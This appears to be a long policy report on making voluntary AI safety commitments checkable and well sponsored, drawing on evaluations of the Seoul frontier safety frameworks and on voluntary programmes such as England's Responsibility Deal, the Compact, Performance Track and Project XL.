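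A precise pledge could still do little for health. Knai and colleagues placed the alcohol pledges near the bottom of the "ladder of intervention", a scale that runs from doing nothing, through giving people information, to removing choices. The food pledges did not reflect the measures with the best evidence behind them, which were changes to prices, limits on marketing and cuts in sugar. A designer therefore has to ask whether an action would reduce harm before deciding how to measure it.

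Under some pledges, partners also favoured the easier actions. *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) examined 22 actions that the government suggested under four physical activity pledges. Of the 155 organisations that signed the pledge on exercise guidelines, 62% planned to tell staff, customers or local people about the guidelines. Of the 107 that signed the pledge on exercise in the community, none planned to open their facilities at weekends. Both choices complied with the pledges. Under the active travel pledge, by contrast, 41% of the 128 signatories planned to provide showers, changing rooms and lockers, but only 9% planned to promote local walking and cycling routes to customers.

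#### How much the deal added

To estimate additionality, the evaluators read the partners' delivery plans and asked whether each action would have happened anyway. For the physical activity pledges, four researchers analysed the plans independently and then agreed their findings in pairs. They gave each plan one of five codes:

1. The deal had clearly or very probably prompted all the actions, or made them happen sooner.
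2. The deal had possibly prompted the planned actions.
3. The actions were already under way or had nothing to do with the deal.
4. The plan contained too little information to judge.
5. The organisation had not supplied a plan.

An employer that had offered gym membership and a cycle-to-work scheme for years before the deal, for example, would receive a 3.

The evaluators attributed only a minority of actions to the deal in every network: 26% for food, 15% for physical activity, 11% for alcohol and 7% for health at work. The figure for food is the least certain, since Knai and colleagues say only that the deal "might have" encouraged those actions. The interviews were consistent with these figures. One person from business expected that 99% of the pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway".

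These percentages are judgements about written plans. The researchers took the partners' statements at face value, which probably made the deal look more effective than it was, because organisations had no reason to understate their response. But they could also have missed cases where a company kept an existing programme going because it had publicly promised to, since a plan wouldn't show this. They also had no baseline from before the deal and no comparable group of companies outside it, and most of the progress reports on physical activity were unavailable.

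#### Why the weak terms persisted

Companies told the evaluators that they had joined mainly to meet their own social responsibility goals and improve their reputations, and to a lesser extent to avoid regulation. Vague pledges gave them those benefits without requiring major changes. This attracted more partners, most of them from industry, which strengthened industry's position in the networks that wrote the pledges.

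Some businesses complained of an "uneven playing field", because competitors that stayed out of the deal faced no penalty and could still benefit from it. Some food companies told journalists that they would prefer regulation for this reason. A company that has already decided to bear the cost of a measure may therefore support stricter terms, and officials could look for such companies before drafting.

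Knai and colleagues found that the deal's wide membership largely met one condition from the research literature, which is that a scheme should include the leading companies and cover as much of the market as possible. They found that the deal failed three others, which call for specific targets, independent monitoring and clear consequences. They acknowledge that businesses might judge the deal a success by their own standards.

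Lansley's comparison with legislation is harder to test, because England did not legislate for the same measures at the same time. But most of the actions were already under way, so the deal can't have added much. The government quietly wound it down from 2015.

### A Dutch programme with looser pledges

A similar Dutch programme, All About Health, had even looser terms and lasted longer. Organisations wrote their own pledges, which imposed no mandatory requirements. A small office funded by the health ministry publicised the signings and arranged events where partners could learn from one another. The Dutch government extended the programme for five years in 2016, and by January 2018, 684 organisations had signed 374 pledges.

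Bekker and colleagues compared the two programmes using interviews and documents from their evaluations. Neither programme penalised organisations that broke a pledge or stayed out, and neither met the conditions that earlier research linked with effective agreements. Many Dutch partners, like the English ones, pledged things they were already doing, but they also said signing had given their plans new impetus and led them to do more.

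The researchers attribute the difference partly to who took part. Large companies dominated the English food and alcohol networks, while the Dutch programme consisted mostly of charities, public bodies and small local organisations, with a few large businesses. They also point to the Dutch tradition of making policy by consensus, which they contrast with more adversarial relations between government and outside groups in the United Kingdom.

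Some of the Dutch partners added checks that the programme did not require. Heineken and the national sports association ran a campaign on responsible drinking in sports clubs, in which 18-year-olds made unannounced visits to see whether the bars were following the rules.

Bekker and colleagues did not examine whether either programme improved health. The Dutch programme's survival shows that it kept the support of its partners and the ministry, but not that it had much effect. Its approach also depended on partners that largely shared its aims. AI developers share some aims, and a loose agreement might help them compare testing methods. But when a promise would delay a product and give a rival the advantage, their position is closer to that of the English drinks companies.

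### Which Seoul signatories have published a framework

The Seoul commitments have a broad membership and at least one term that anyone can check. Signatories had until the February 2025 summit in France to publish their safety frameworks.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a frontier safety policy, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The twelve were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

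METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list of the frameworks, names six of the eight companies as not having published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. Someone who counted any document with "safety" or "governance" in its title could report that fourteen of the twenty companies had published a framework, instead of twelve. The Seoul text helps to settle which documents count because it lists what a framework has to contain, including thresholds for severe risk.

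The Future of Life Institute provided a partial update in July 2026, reporting from evidence up to 3 June that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. That may satisfy the code, but it doesn't fulfil a promise to publish the framework.

A 60% publication rate ten months after the deadline is poor for a promise that requires only a document. Still, the precise wording was useful because it let outsiders name the companies that had missed the deadline. The commitment can't be credited with all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic and some others had begun to publish theirs before the Seoul summit.

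The wide membership had limits too. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, and two of China's best-known developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not signed at all. But both had joined a Chinese scheme, under which seventeen companies promised the state-backed AI Industry Alliance in December 2024 that they would assess the safety of their models before release and test them throughout their life cycles. Compliance with that scheme is also hard to check. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of thirteen Chinese developers by the consultancy Concordia AI, in which only three had published the results of risk evaluations. Governments that can't persuade a foreign developer to sign their text could still ask it to publish evidence that it is keeping its promises at home.

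Signing the Seoul commitments is also a poor guide to a company's wider safety record. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026, seven had signed. The signatories included the four developers with the highest grades, but also Mistral, which came last. xAI, another signatory, scored lower than Alibaba, which had not signed. Careful developers signed too, so this isn't evidence of adverse selection.

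### What the published frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the contents of all twelve frameworks. The researchers worked for SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk.

#### How the scoring worked

The team drew up 65 criteria from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Within each heading, some criteria counted for more than others. The team scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% if the text did not mention it to 100% if it met the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others then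 checked all the scores for consistency.

A promise that a company "may consider" pausing development scored lower than a promise that it would pause, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider something.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%. Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria, and Company A scores 80% and 10%, an average of 45%, while Company B scores 20% and 50%, an average of 35%. A company that copied A on the first criterion and B on the second would average 65%. For the twelve real frameworks, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

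| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The largest gap was in governance. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on using internal auditors. Other industries already use these arrangements, so a negotiator could ask for them without waiting for new research. Even the best risk analysis was weaker. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test.

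#### How far to trust the scores

A score of 18% measures how well the text of a company's framework meets criteria for what a mature industry might do, not how many of its promises the company kept. The Seoul commitments required much less than these criteria. Because the researchers judged only the text, a company with good private practices but a framework with little detail would score badly. A company can also do less than its framework says. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report.

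The scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they agree. The results are partly out of date because the team scored the version of Anthropic's policy from before the February 2026 changes.

The peer ceiling also calls for some caution. At least one company has made each promise, but none has made them all, and keeping them all could be much more burdensome. The ceiling is mainly useful in negotiation. If a developer says a term is impractical, officials can check whether a competitor has already adopted it.

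Revisions can also make a framework harder to check. A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those on hacking. The final version, released in August, left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that xAI removed them for this reason, and an outsider could not establish that from the documents. But with the thresholds gone, nobody could use the framework to show that Grok 4 had crossed them.

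The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. A commitment that relies on company frameworks could limit this by setting some minimum terms in its own text. A company could then strengthen those terms alone but would need the other parties' agreement to weaken them.

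### Rewriting a vague promise

Legislators have already written AI safety duties that an outsider can test. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it and lists four kinds of event that count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Voluntary commitments can be just as precise, even if no court can enforce them.

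The White House commitments of 2023 contain a much looser promise. Under the heading of research on societal risks, the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who try to prevent a company's products from causing harm. A company could claim to have done this by hiring one more person or renaming the team, and it would have complied as fully as a company that gave its team a veto over every release.

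To make the promise checkable, a drafter first has to decide what "empowering" should achieve. One reasonable aim is for the people responsible for safety to see test results in time to object, and to be able to make the company's leaders confront the objection. This would address an existing gap. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

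The drafter can then fill in the missing parts.

| Part | In the 2023 wording | In the rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The company in general | The chief executive, the head of trust and safety, and the board |
| Action | "Empowering" a team | Share test results, and hold a board vote on any written objection |
| Threshold | None | A model offered to more than 100,000 people, or one that has reached a danger threshold in the company's safety framework |
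| Deadline | None | Results at least ten working days before release, and a public statement within 30 days after it |
| Evidence | None | The public statement and the dated records behind it |

The full promise might read:

> From 1 January 2027, the chief executive will give the head of trust and safety the complete results of the company's safety tests at least ten working days before the company offers a new or replacement model to more than 100,000 people. The same rule applies before anyone outside the company uses a model that has reached a danger threshold in the company's safety framework. If the head objects in writing, the company will not release the model until the board has voted on the objection. Within 30 days after the release, the company will publish the date the head received the results, whether the head objected, and how the board voted. The company will keep the dated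 records for five years and show them to its external auditor.

Suppose a company releases a model to the public on Monday 15 March 2027, and its records show that the head of trust and safety received the results on Monday 8 March. The company has broken its promise, because the head had five working days instead of ten. An auditor can establish this without judging whether the team feels empowered.

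The second threshold is needed because a company may give a powerful model to a few dozen organisations long before the public can use it. One weakness is that the company sets the danger thresholds in its own framework. A government with enough technical staff could replace the company's thresholds with a common test. The public statement comes after the release so that competitors don't learn the company's plans in advance.

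A company could follow every word of this promise and still ignore its safety staff. The chief executive may appoint a safety head who never objects, or one who fears dismissal. A year without objections could mean that the models were safe or that the head kept quiet. The board can also vote to release a model despite a serious warning. The promise would only ensure that the directors made that decision themselves and that the public knew about it.

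The promise may also add little at some companies. If one company already gives its head of trust and safety ten days' notice and another gives two, the promise changes much more at the second. Each company should therefore publish, before signing, how much notice it already gives and who can overrule an objection. England's evaluators had to infer this kind of information from delivery plans.

The ten-day rule would not delay a company that normally finishes its tests three weeks before a release, but one that tests until the last day would have to wait two weeks or start testing earlier. If an important competitor refuses to sign for this reason, officials could offer to reduce the period to five days. That would be a weaker promise, but an auditor could still check it. If they accepted "reasonable notice" instead, each company would decide for itself what was reasonable.

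## Securing senior sponsors in government and in companies

When a developer's outside tests overrun, the head of safety can ask for a later release date, but usually only a more senior executive can agree to one. Similarly, a civil servant who wants a company to explain a missed promise may need a minister to ask. Both need a senior sponsor, someone with authority over budgets and decisions who is accountable for the organisation carrying out the commitment.

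### Sponsors and champions

*The Design and Implementation of Cross-Sector Collaborations* (Bryson, Crosby and Stone, 2006) reviews research on partnerships between government, business and charities, and distinguishes sponsors from champions. A sponsor uses their authority, prestige and access to resources to help the partnership, often without joining its daily work. A champion keeps the work moving by organising meetings, chasing late tasks and helping people agree. The review proposes that partnerships with both are more likely to succeed.

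The Intersector Project's *A Research Agenda to Advance Cross-Sector Collaboration* (2017) uses a definition of cross-sector partnership in which organisations from different sectors achieve something together that one sector could not achieve separately. Testing an unreleased AI model for national security risks fits this definition because the company has the model and the government has classified knowledge about weapons and hacking.

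The table shows how the two roles might divide the work if a developer has promised outside tests of every major model.

| Problem | What the champion does | What the sponsor does |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team has no money for outside testers | Finds suitable testers and estimates the cost | Approves the budget |
| The product team wants to release the model before the tests finish | Works out how long the remaining tests will take | Decides whether to postpone the release |
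| The company releases a model without the tests | Records what happened and proposes a remedy | Explains the failure to the government and the public |

A champion can often make a lot of progress through persuasion and favours, but needs a sponsor to overrule a product team. If there is no champion, the budget a sponsor approves may go unspent. One person could do both jobs at a small start-up, but the chief executive of a large developer is unlikely to have time to chase late test reports.

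### The Compact between government and charities in England

In 1998 the British government and voluntary organisations in England agreed the Compact, a set of principles for working together that had no legal force. Government departments were responsible for keeping many of its promises, so the case shows what sponsorship involves inside a large bureaucracy. The coalition government relaunched the Compact in December 2010, partly to make departments more accountable for following it.

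The National Audit Office's *Central government's implementation of the national Compact* (2012) examined nine departments that accounted for 98% of central government's spending with charities. All nine had a senior responsible officer for the Compact, and in at least two this officer reported directly to a member of the departmental board. But some officials meant to champion the Compact did not know who their counterparts in other departments were, and neither did the charities. Charities told the auditors that departments needed stronger and more visible leadership.

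The officers also had few staff. In six departments, the Compact was one part of one person's job. The other three had teams of three or four, which also handled other civil society matters. The Office for Civil Society, the part of the Cabinet Office responsible for the Compact across government, estimated that it spent the equivalent of one day a week of one person's time on it. One department was unsure whether the Cabinet Office or the Department for Communities and Local Government was in charge of the Compact.

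Central support had shrunk around the time of the relaunch:

- The Cabinet Office published its last annual report on the Compact in January 2010 and then stopped funding the work.
- Departmental liaison officers, who had met every quarter, stopped meeting in early 2011.
- In March 2011 the government abolished the Commission for the Compact, the independent body that oversaw it, and did not transfer the commission's objectives to anyone else.
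- A group of ministers was supposed to monitor progress and deal with breaches. It met three times, did not discuss the Compact after the relaunch, and no longer existed by the time of the audit.

It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because most of the Compact's principles were too broad to measure. One exception was a promise to allow 12 weeks for formal written consultations, where appropriate, or to explain why the period was shorter. Of the 209 consultations the nine departments had published since the relaunch, 40% allowed less time, and 54% of those gave no apparent explanation. About 45 consultations, or more than one in five, therefore met neither part of the promise. The National Audit Office treated the figures as a rough guide, since some of the consultations may not have concerned charities.

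None of the nine departments had a specific system for monitoring the Compact. They relied on complaints, and eight knew of none since the relaunch. A programme that took up cases for charities had recorded 130 allegations of non-compliance between 2006 and October 2011, but only seven under the relaunched Compact. The decline could mean departments were behaving better even as central support shrank. Charities may also have kept quiet, perhaps because they depended on the same departments for money.

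The auditors found little evidence that implementation was "fundamentally flawed", but they recommended more visible leadership and better monitoring. Nick Hurd, the minister for civil society, publicly supported the Compact and welcomed the findings in *The Minister welcomes NAO report on the Compact*. Three years later, the auditors found that departments had been slow to act on the recommendations (Civil Society, *Government departments have made slow progress on Compact recommendations, says NAO*, 2015). As a Cabinet Office minister, Hurd could promote the Compact but did not control other departments' budgets or staff, so each department needed its own sponsor to assign someone to work on it.

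### Performance Track

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave much stronger support to Performance Track, a voluntary programme it launched in 2000, near the end of Bill Clinton's presidency. Factories and other sites set themselves environmental goals that went beyond legal requirements, and in return received public recognition and other benefits, such as a lower priority for routine inspections.

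According to *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), EPA officials called Performance Track their "flagship" voluntary programme and a model for transforming environmental regulation. They repeatedly claimed that it had attracted hundreds of the country's best environmental performers and led them to make significant improvements.

The evidence did not support those claims. Coglianese and Nash found that nobody could show that the members were top performers. Members stood out most for their readiness to engage with government and community groups. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general found that only some members performed better than average, and that the programme had not connected its activities closely enough to its goals. *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, Coglianese and Nash's article in The Regulatory Review, concluded that the programme "never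 achieved any demonstrable success".

Adding up members' improvements could not have shown whether the programme caused them, because members who chose their own goals could easily choose improvements they had already planned. The EPA's leaders also had a reason to accept flattering figures, because they had publicly staked their reputations on the programme.

Lisa Jackson, head of the EPA under President Barack Obama, ended Performance Track with a memorandum in March 2009. An opinion column in Common Dreams (2009) welcomed her decision as a sign that the agency would be tougher on polluters after the Bush years. But a change of administration cannot be the whole explanation, because the programme had survived the change from Clinton to Bush in 2001. The EPA's new leaders may have closed it because their predecessors had praised it heavily, because nobody could demonstrate its benefits,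 or for both reasons.

Performance Track shows that enthusiastic sponsors can keep a programme going for years without making it effective. It also suggests that a sponsor could protect a good programme from a successor by having someone else measure its results early. A new leader would then have to explain why a programme with proven benefits should end.

### Who inherited the 2023 commitments

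The 2023 White House commitments had very senior backing in both government and the companies, but the text assigned no official or agency to check what the companies did and set no review date.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not end the companies' commitments, which were separate from the order. Congress had not passed the regulation that was meant to replace those commitments.

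The new administration does not appear to have made anyone responsible for the commitments. The nearest successor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office. Its work overlaps with the promises to use outside testers and share information about dangerous capabilities. No official has an obvious duty to ask about the other promises, such as watermarks, public reports on new models or research on risks to society.

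In March 2025 the Midas Project, a campaign group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. Deleting a web page breaks none of the eight promises. A government sponsor would still have had good reason to ask what the deletion meant, but in this case campaigners raised the question.

The administration assigned responsibility more clearly for its own new voluntary testing programme. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the job to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security. The secretaries of War and Homeland Security were to act through their departments' signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. The order did not, however, settle who should look after the 2023 commitments.

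Even the new programme depended heavily on the president. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing.

The people drafting a commitment can make it less dependent on its current sponsors by assigning each promise to an office likely to outlast them. They could require the head of that office to publish an annual list of the evidence each company has supplied. A new administration could still abandon the commitment, but it would have to stop publishing the list, which outsiders would notice.

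### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces his announcement. The group has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who heads it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
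- Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told the group to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. The group also coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

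The US AI task force led by Jay Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on how much responsibility the federal government should take for it, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Clayton has said the task force will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

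At first the group had no stated role in enforcing the accord. It became more active after adopting its charter, which *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". CNA reported that members of the group met the signatories on 3 December and set dates for parts of the accord. By then the group was doing some of a sponsor's work, whether or not anyone had formally given it the job.

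It is well placed to settle disputes because its leaders have direct access to the president. Two of them also run organisations that matter to AI companies, since Ferguson's commission is investigating several developers and Michael's department is a potential customer. A company that ignored a junior official might well respond to either of them.

The group's resources are less certain. Trump's announcement mentioned no budget or staff, and all four leaders have other demanding jobs. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has no background in the technology industry. A sponsor doesn't need to be a technical expert, but Clayton will need champions who can read a test report and tell him when a company's answer is inadequate. If those champions can give the accord only one day a week, the group could repeat the Compact's experience.

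It is also unclear what the group will answer for. Its 120-day report concerns the risks of AI and the government's role, so the group could deliver it on time without showing whether any signatory had kept its promises. Trump's two aims could also conflict, for example if a safety test delayed an American model while a Chinese competitor caught up, and the announcement doesn't rank them.

Clayton has pointed to finance as a precedent because regulators and banks worked out risk models together. But financial regulators can punish a bank that breaks the rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, told Axios that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility. If officials take that view, the most important sponsors will be inside the companies.

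### What a chief executive's signature secures

Five chief executives signed the accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Signatures at this level make it hard for anyone in the company to dismiss the accord later as the work of the public relations department. A safety manager who needs help from another team can point to the signature. The leaders have also staked their own reputations on the accord.

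A company needs money and staff to keep a safety commitment, no matter who signs it. Suppose a company promises outside tests of all six models it plans to release in a year, and each set of tests costs $2 million and takes five engineers two weeks. The company needs $12 million and 60 weeks of engineers' time. If it budgets only $4 million for the year's tests, it can pay to test only two of the six models.

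Signatories of the accord may have had little time to work out its cost. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. If the source is right, the companies went from an idea to a signed text in about a week. Zuckerberg's early involvement may make him a more committed sponsor, but it doesn't show that Meta had worked out the cost.

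Executives also leave. Three of the seven leaders who represented their companies at the White House in July 2023 left those jobs within two years: Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services, Nick Clegg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection. Suleyman took most of Inflection's staff with him to Microsoft. Inflection remained a signatory, but its business had changed.

A government could ask each company to submit a one-page plan when it signs. The plan would list the sponsor, the champion, who takes over if either leaves, and the first year's budget and staff time. After three months, an official could check whether the company had hired the staff and released the money. The government would then learn of problems long before anyone could judge the effect on safety.

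#### What a board committee adds

Signatories of the accord have also agreed to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee. Such a committee can question the chief executive in ways employees usually can't. It can also keep asking about a commitment after the executive who signed it has left. If it keeps minutes, the company has a record of what its directors knew and when.

Managers can still leave out the most troubling test results if they choose which ones the committee sees. This would be harder if the committee had direct access to the external auditor and the head of safety. The directors also need some independence from the chief executive. That is difficult at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

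A committee that is supposed to influence releases also needs the power to meet at short notice, and managers need to be required to call it when a model reaches a danger threshold. If the committee meets only on 31 January and 30 April, it will not discuss a model released on 10 February until eleven weeks later. It can then criticise the decision, but millions of people may already be using the model.

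### Whether sponsorship causes success

Leaders like to sponsor projects that are going well. If they mostly choose commitments that would have succeeded anyway, sponsored commitments will have better results than unsponsored ones, even if the sponsors contribute nothing.

Performance Track partly answers this objection, because EPA leaders supported it for years without proof that it worked. They may still have been responding to apparent success, such as growing membership. Their strong support also did not lead to demonstrable environmental gains, which counts against a simple claim that sponsorship produces results.

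The Compact shows that appointing a senior person is a poor measure of sponsorship. All nine departments had a responsible officer, so scoring them on that alone would have given every one full marks, including those where one employee handled the Compact alongside other work. We cannot tell from the Compact what difference a sponsor makes, because no department lacked one and the auditors did not compare the departments' results.

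*Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, by Coglianese and Nash, compares Performance Track with the Voluntary Protection Programs, in which the US workplace safety regulator recognises employers with good safety management. The workplace scheme survived the change of administration that ended Performance Track. But the two schemes had different agencies, industries and supporters, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much any sponsor contributed.

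Better evidence would come from cases where sponsors leave for reasons unrelated to the commitment, such as illness or an unexpected promotion. If testing budgets fell and deadlines slipped after such departures, but not at similar companies whose sponsors stayed, that would suggest the sponsors had made a difference. The one-page plans would provide a baseline because they would record budgets and staff before anyone knew the results. With only six signatories, though, one or two departures could support only a cautious conclusion.

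## Dealing with resistance inside companies and agencies

A commitment can fail even when the chief executive supports it, because staff two or three levels down have reasons to resist it. Suppose a product manager's bonus depends on releasing a model by 1 June, but the company has promised outside tests that would delay the release until 22 June. Unless someone changes the manager's target, the manager will probably push to shorten the tests or run them after the release.

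Money and legal risk cause resistance too. A safety team may have to pay for a new commitment out of its existing budget. Lawyers may advise against writing a frank report on a failed test, since a court or regulator could later demand it. The safety staff who want the tests may lack the authority to insist on them. In government, officials who enforce the law may see a voluntary programme as a way for companies to avoid it.

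### Symbolic adoption

People who dislike a commitment can let the organisation announce a policy and then carry on working as before. This is called symbolic adoption. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often create formal rules and departments because outsiders expect them, then keep those rules separate from everyday work. The organisation wins approval without disrupting what its staff do. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because executives may believe in a policy and never check whether staff follow it.

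In 2001, James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported that some large US companies had announced they would buy back their own shares, which investors usually welcome, but then bought few or none. This was more common where top executives had more power over the board, and where the company had ties to others that had done the same. Westphal and Zajac had earlier found that share prices rose when companies announced new incentive plans for executives, even if the companies never used them.

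Researchers could detect the empty buyback programmes because a real one leaves a record of money spent. An outsider can check an AI developer's promise in the same way, by working out what record staff would leave if they kept it and then asking for that record.

| Promise | Record it should leave | Innocent reason for a missing record |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts test every major model | Contracts and test reports dated before each release | A government office did the tests and keeps the reports secret |
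| The safety team can object to a release | Some releases with a later date or added safeguards | The models raised no serious concerns |
| Safety researchers get a share of computing power | Usage figures for each quarter | The team was still hiring |

One missing record proves little, because any of the explanations in the last column could account for it. A useful follow-up is to ask the company which recent decision the policy changed. If it can't name one after a dozen releases, either its models were unusually safe or the policy has no influence, and the test results should help show which.

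### Project XL

The EPA met resistance from its own staff over Project XL, a voluntary programme that President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore announced in March 1995. A company, state or local government could propose its own way of protecting the environment. If the EPA agreed, it would relax some of its regulations, and in return the applicant would have to achieve better results than those regulations would have produced.

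Intel, for example, accepted a limit on total air pollution from its factory in Chandler, Arizona, and could then change its equipment without a permit review each time. According to the EPA, this spared Intel 30 to 50 reviews a year and millions of dollars' worth of production delays.

The EPA wanted 50 pilot projects and expected to reach each agreement within six months, according to *Project XL*, an account by Lund, the official who managed the programme.

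#### Who objected

EPA staff suspected that "regulatory flexibility" would mean weaker protection, at a time when many members of Congress were attacking environmental regulation. In *Regulatory Innovation*, a review of three Minnesota projects, Wiessner (2002) says a White House team created the programme too quickly and without consulting many of the staff who would have to run it.

Environmental groups feared that companies would get large benefits for small improvements. State governments wanted to run the programme themselves. Companies wanted credit for pollution cuts they had already made, and worried that citizens could sue them for breaking the rules the EPA had relaxed.

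The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later asked state officials about 20 of their environmental initiatives, only some of which belonged to Project XL. The officials ranked the EPA's culture among the top two federal obstacles for 14 of them (GAO, *Environmental Protection*, 2002). One EPA official described the agency's long reviews as "death by 1,000 cuts".

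By the EPA's account, its staff had a duty to apply the regulations, and campaign groups often sued when staff did not. No law explicitly authorised the agency to accept an alternative, and its reward system did not encourage staff to try new approaches. Officials were therefore safer asking for more information than approving an unusual permit, which would earn them little credit.

Some objections were also about substance. The manufacturer 3M wanted an overall limit on emissions from its plant in Hutchinson, Minnesota. Under the proposal, the plant's actual emissions could have risen while staying below the legal maximum, which the EPA did not consider an improvement. 3M refused to make its promise of better performance enforceable, because it might then have been in breach while polluting far less than the law allowed. With its permit deadline approaching, 3M withdrew. The participants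 had spent thousands of hours on the project, and Wiessner says its failure scared off all but two other companies in the state.

#### Time, cost and number of projects

Under the original process, agreements took two years or more instead of six months. Andersen, a window manufacturer, signed one in June 1999, but Wiessner expected its permit to take more than four years in all. She attributes much of the delay to the EPA, where at least five offices had to consider each project. Andersen added to the delay by withholding information it feared regulators might use against it. An AI developer whose lawyers have the same fear could similarly delay a testing agreement.

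*The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL* (Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues) puts the average cost of setting up a project at $460,000. The company or other applicant bore $350,000 and the EPA's regional office $110,000. The total excludes costs to the EPA's headquarters. It comes from a telephone survey of only 11 projects, according to *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (Blackman and Mazurek, 1999).

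About half the cost came from dealing with the EPA, and only a fifth from negotiating with local residents and other interested groups. People on both sides blamed unclear guidelines about what counted as better performance and poor coordination between EPA offices. More complex proposals cost more, so the process discouraged the ambitious experiments the programme was supposed to attract.

By May 1998, three years after the launch, only seven projects were under way, according to the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official journal. By August 1999 there were 14, and in January 2002 GAO reported more than 50 approved projects. An earlier EPA directory also listed more than 50, but that included proposals. Only 16 of those had been running for a year or more, and the other 37 were newer or still in development.

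Lund reported that three projects under way in 1997 and 1998 had eliminated 20,853 tons of common air pollutants. That figure depends on the baselines the EPA negotiated with each company, and 3M's case shows how open to dispute a baseline could be.

The EPA's enforcement staff worried, among other things, about the agency bargaining with a company while taking action against it, so the EPA turned away applicants that were under criminal investigation or facing certain enforcement actions. The US government now has the same problem with AI developers, because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of them, also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. A written rule that joining a voluntary programme does not protect a company from investigation would reassure enforcement officials, though it might deter some companies.

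### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. A new team called Superalignment would do the work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. AI researchers need computing power to train and test models, so the promise amounted to a budget. OpenAI made it to the public and not to a government, but it met the kind of internal resistance that a formal commitment can face.

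Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the group had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests.

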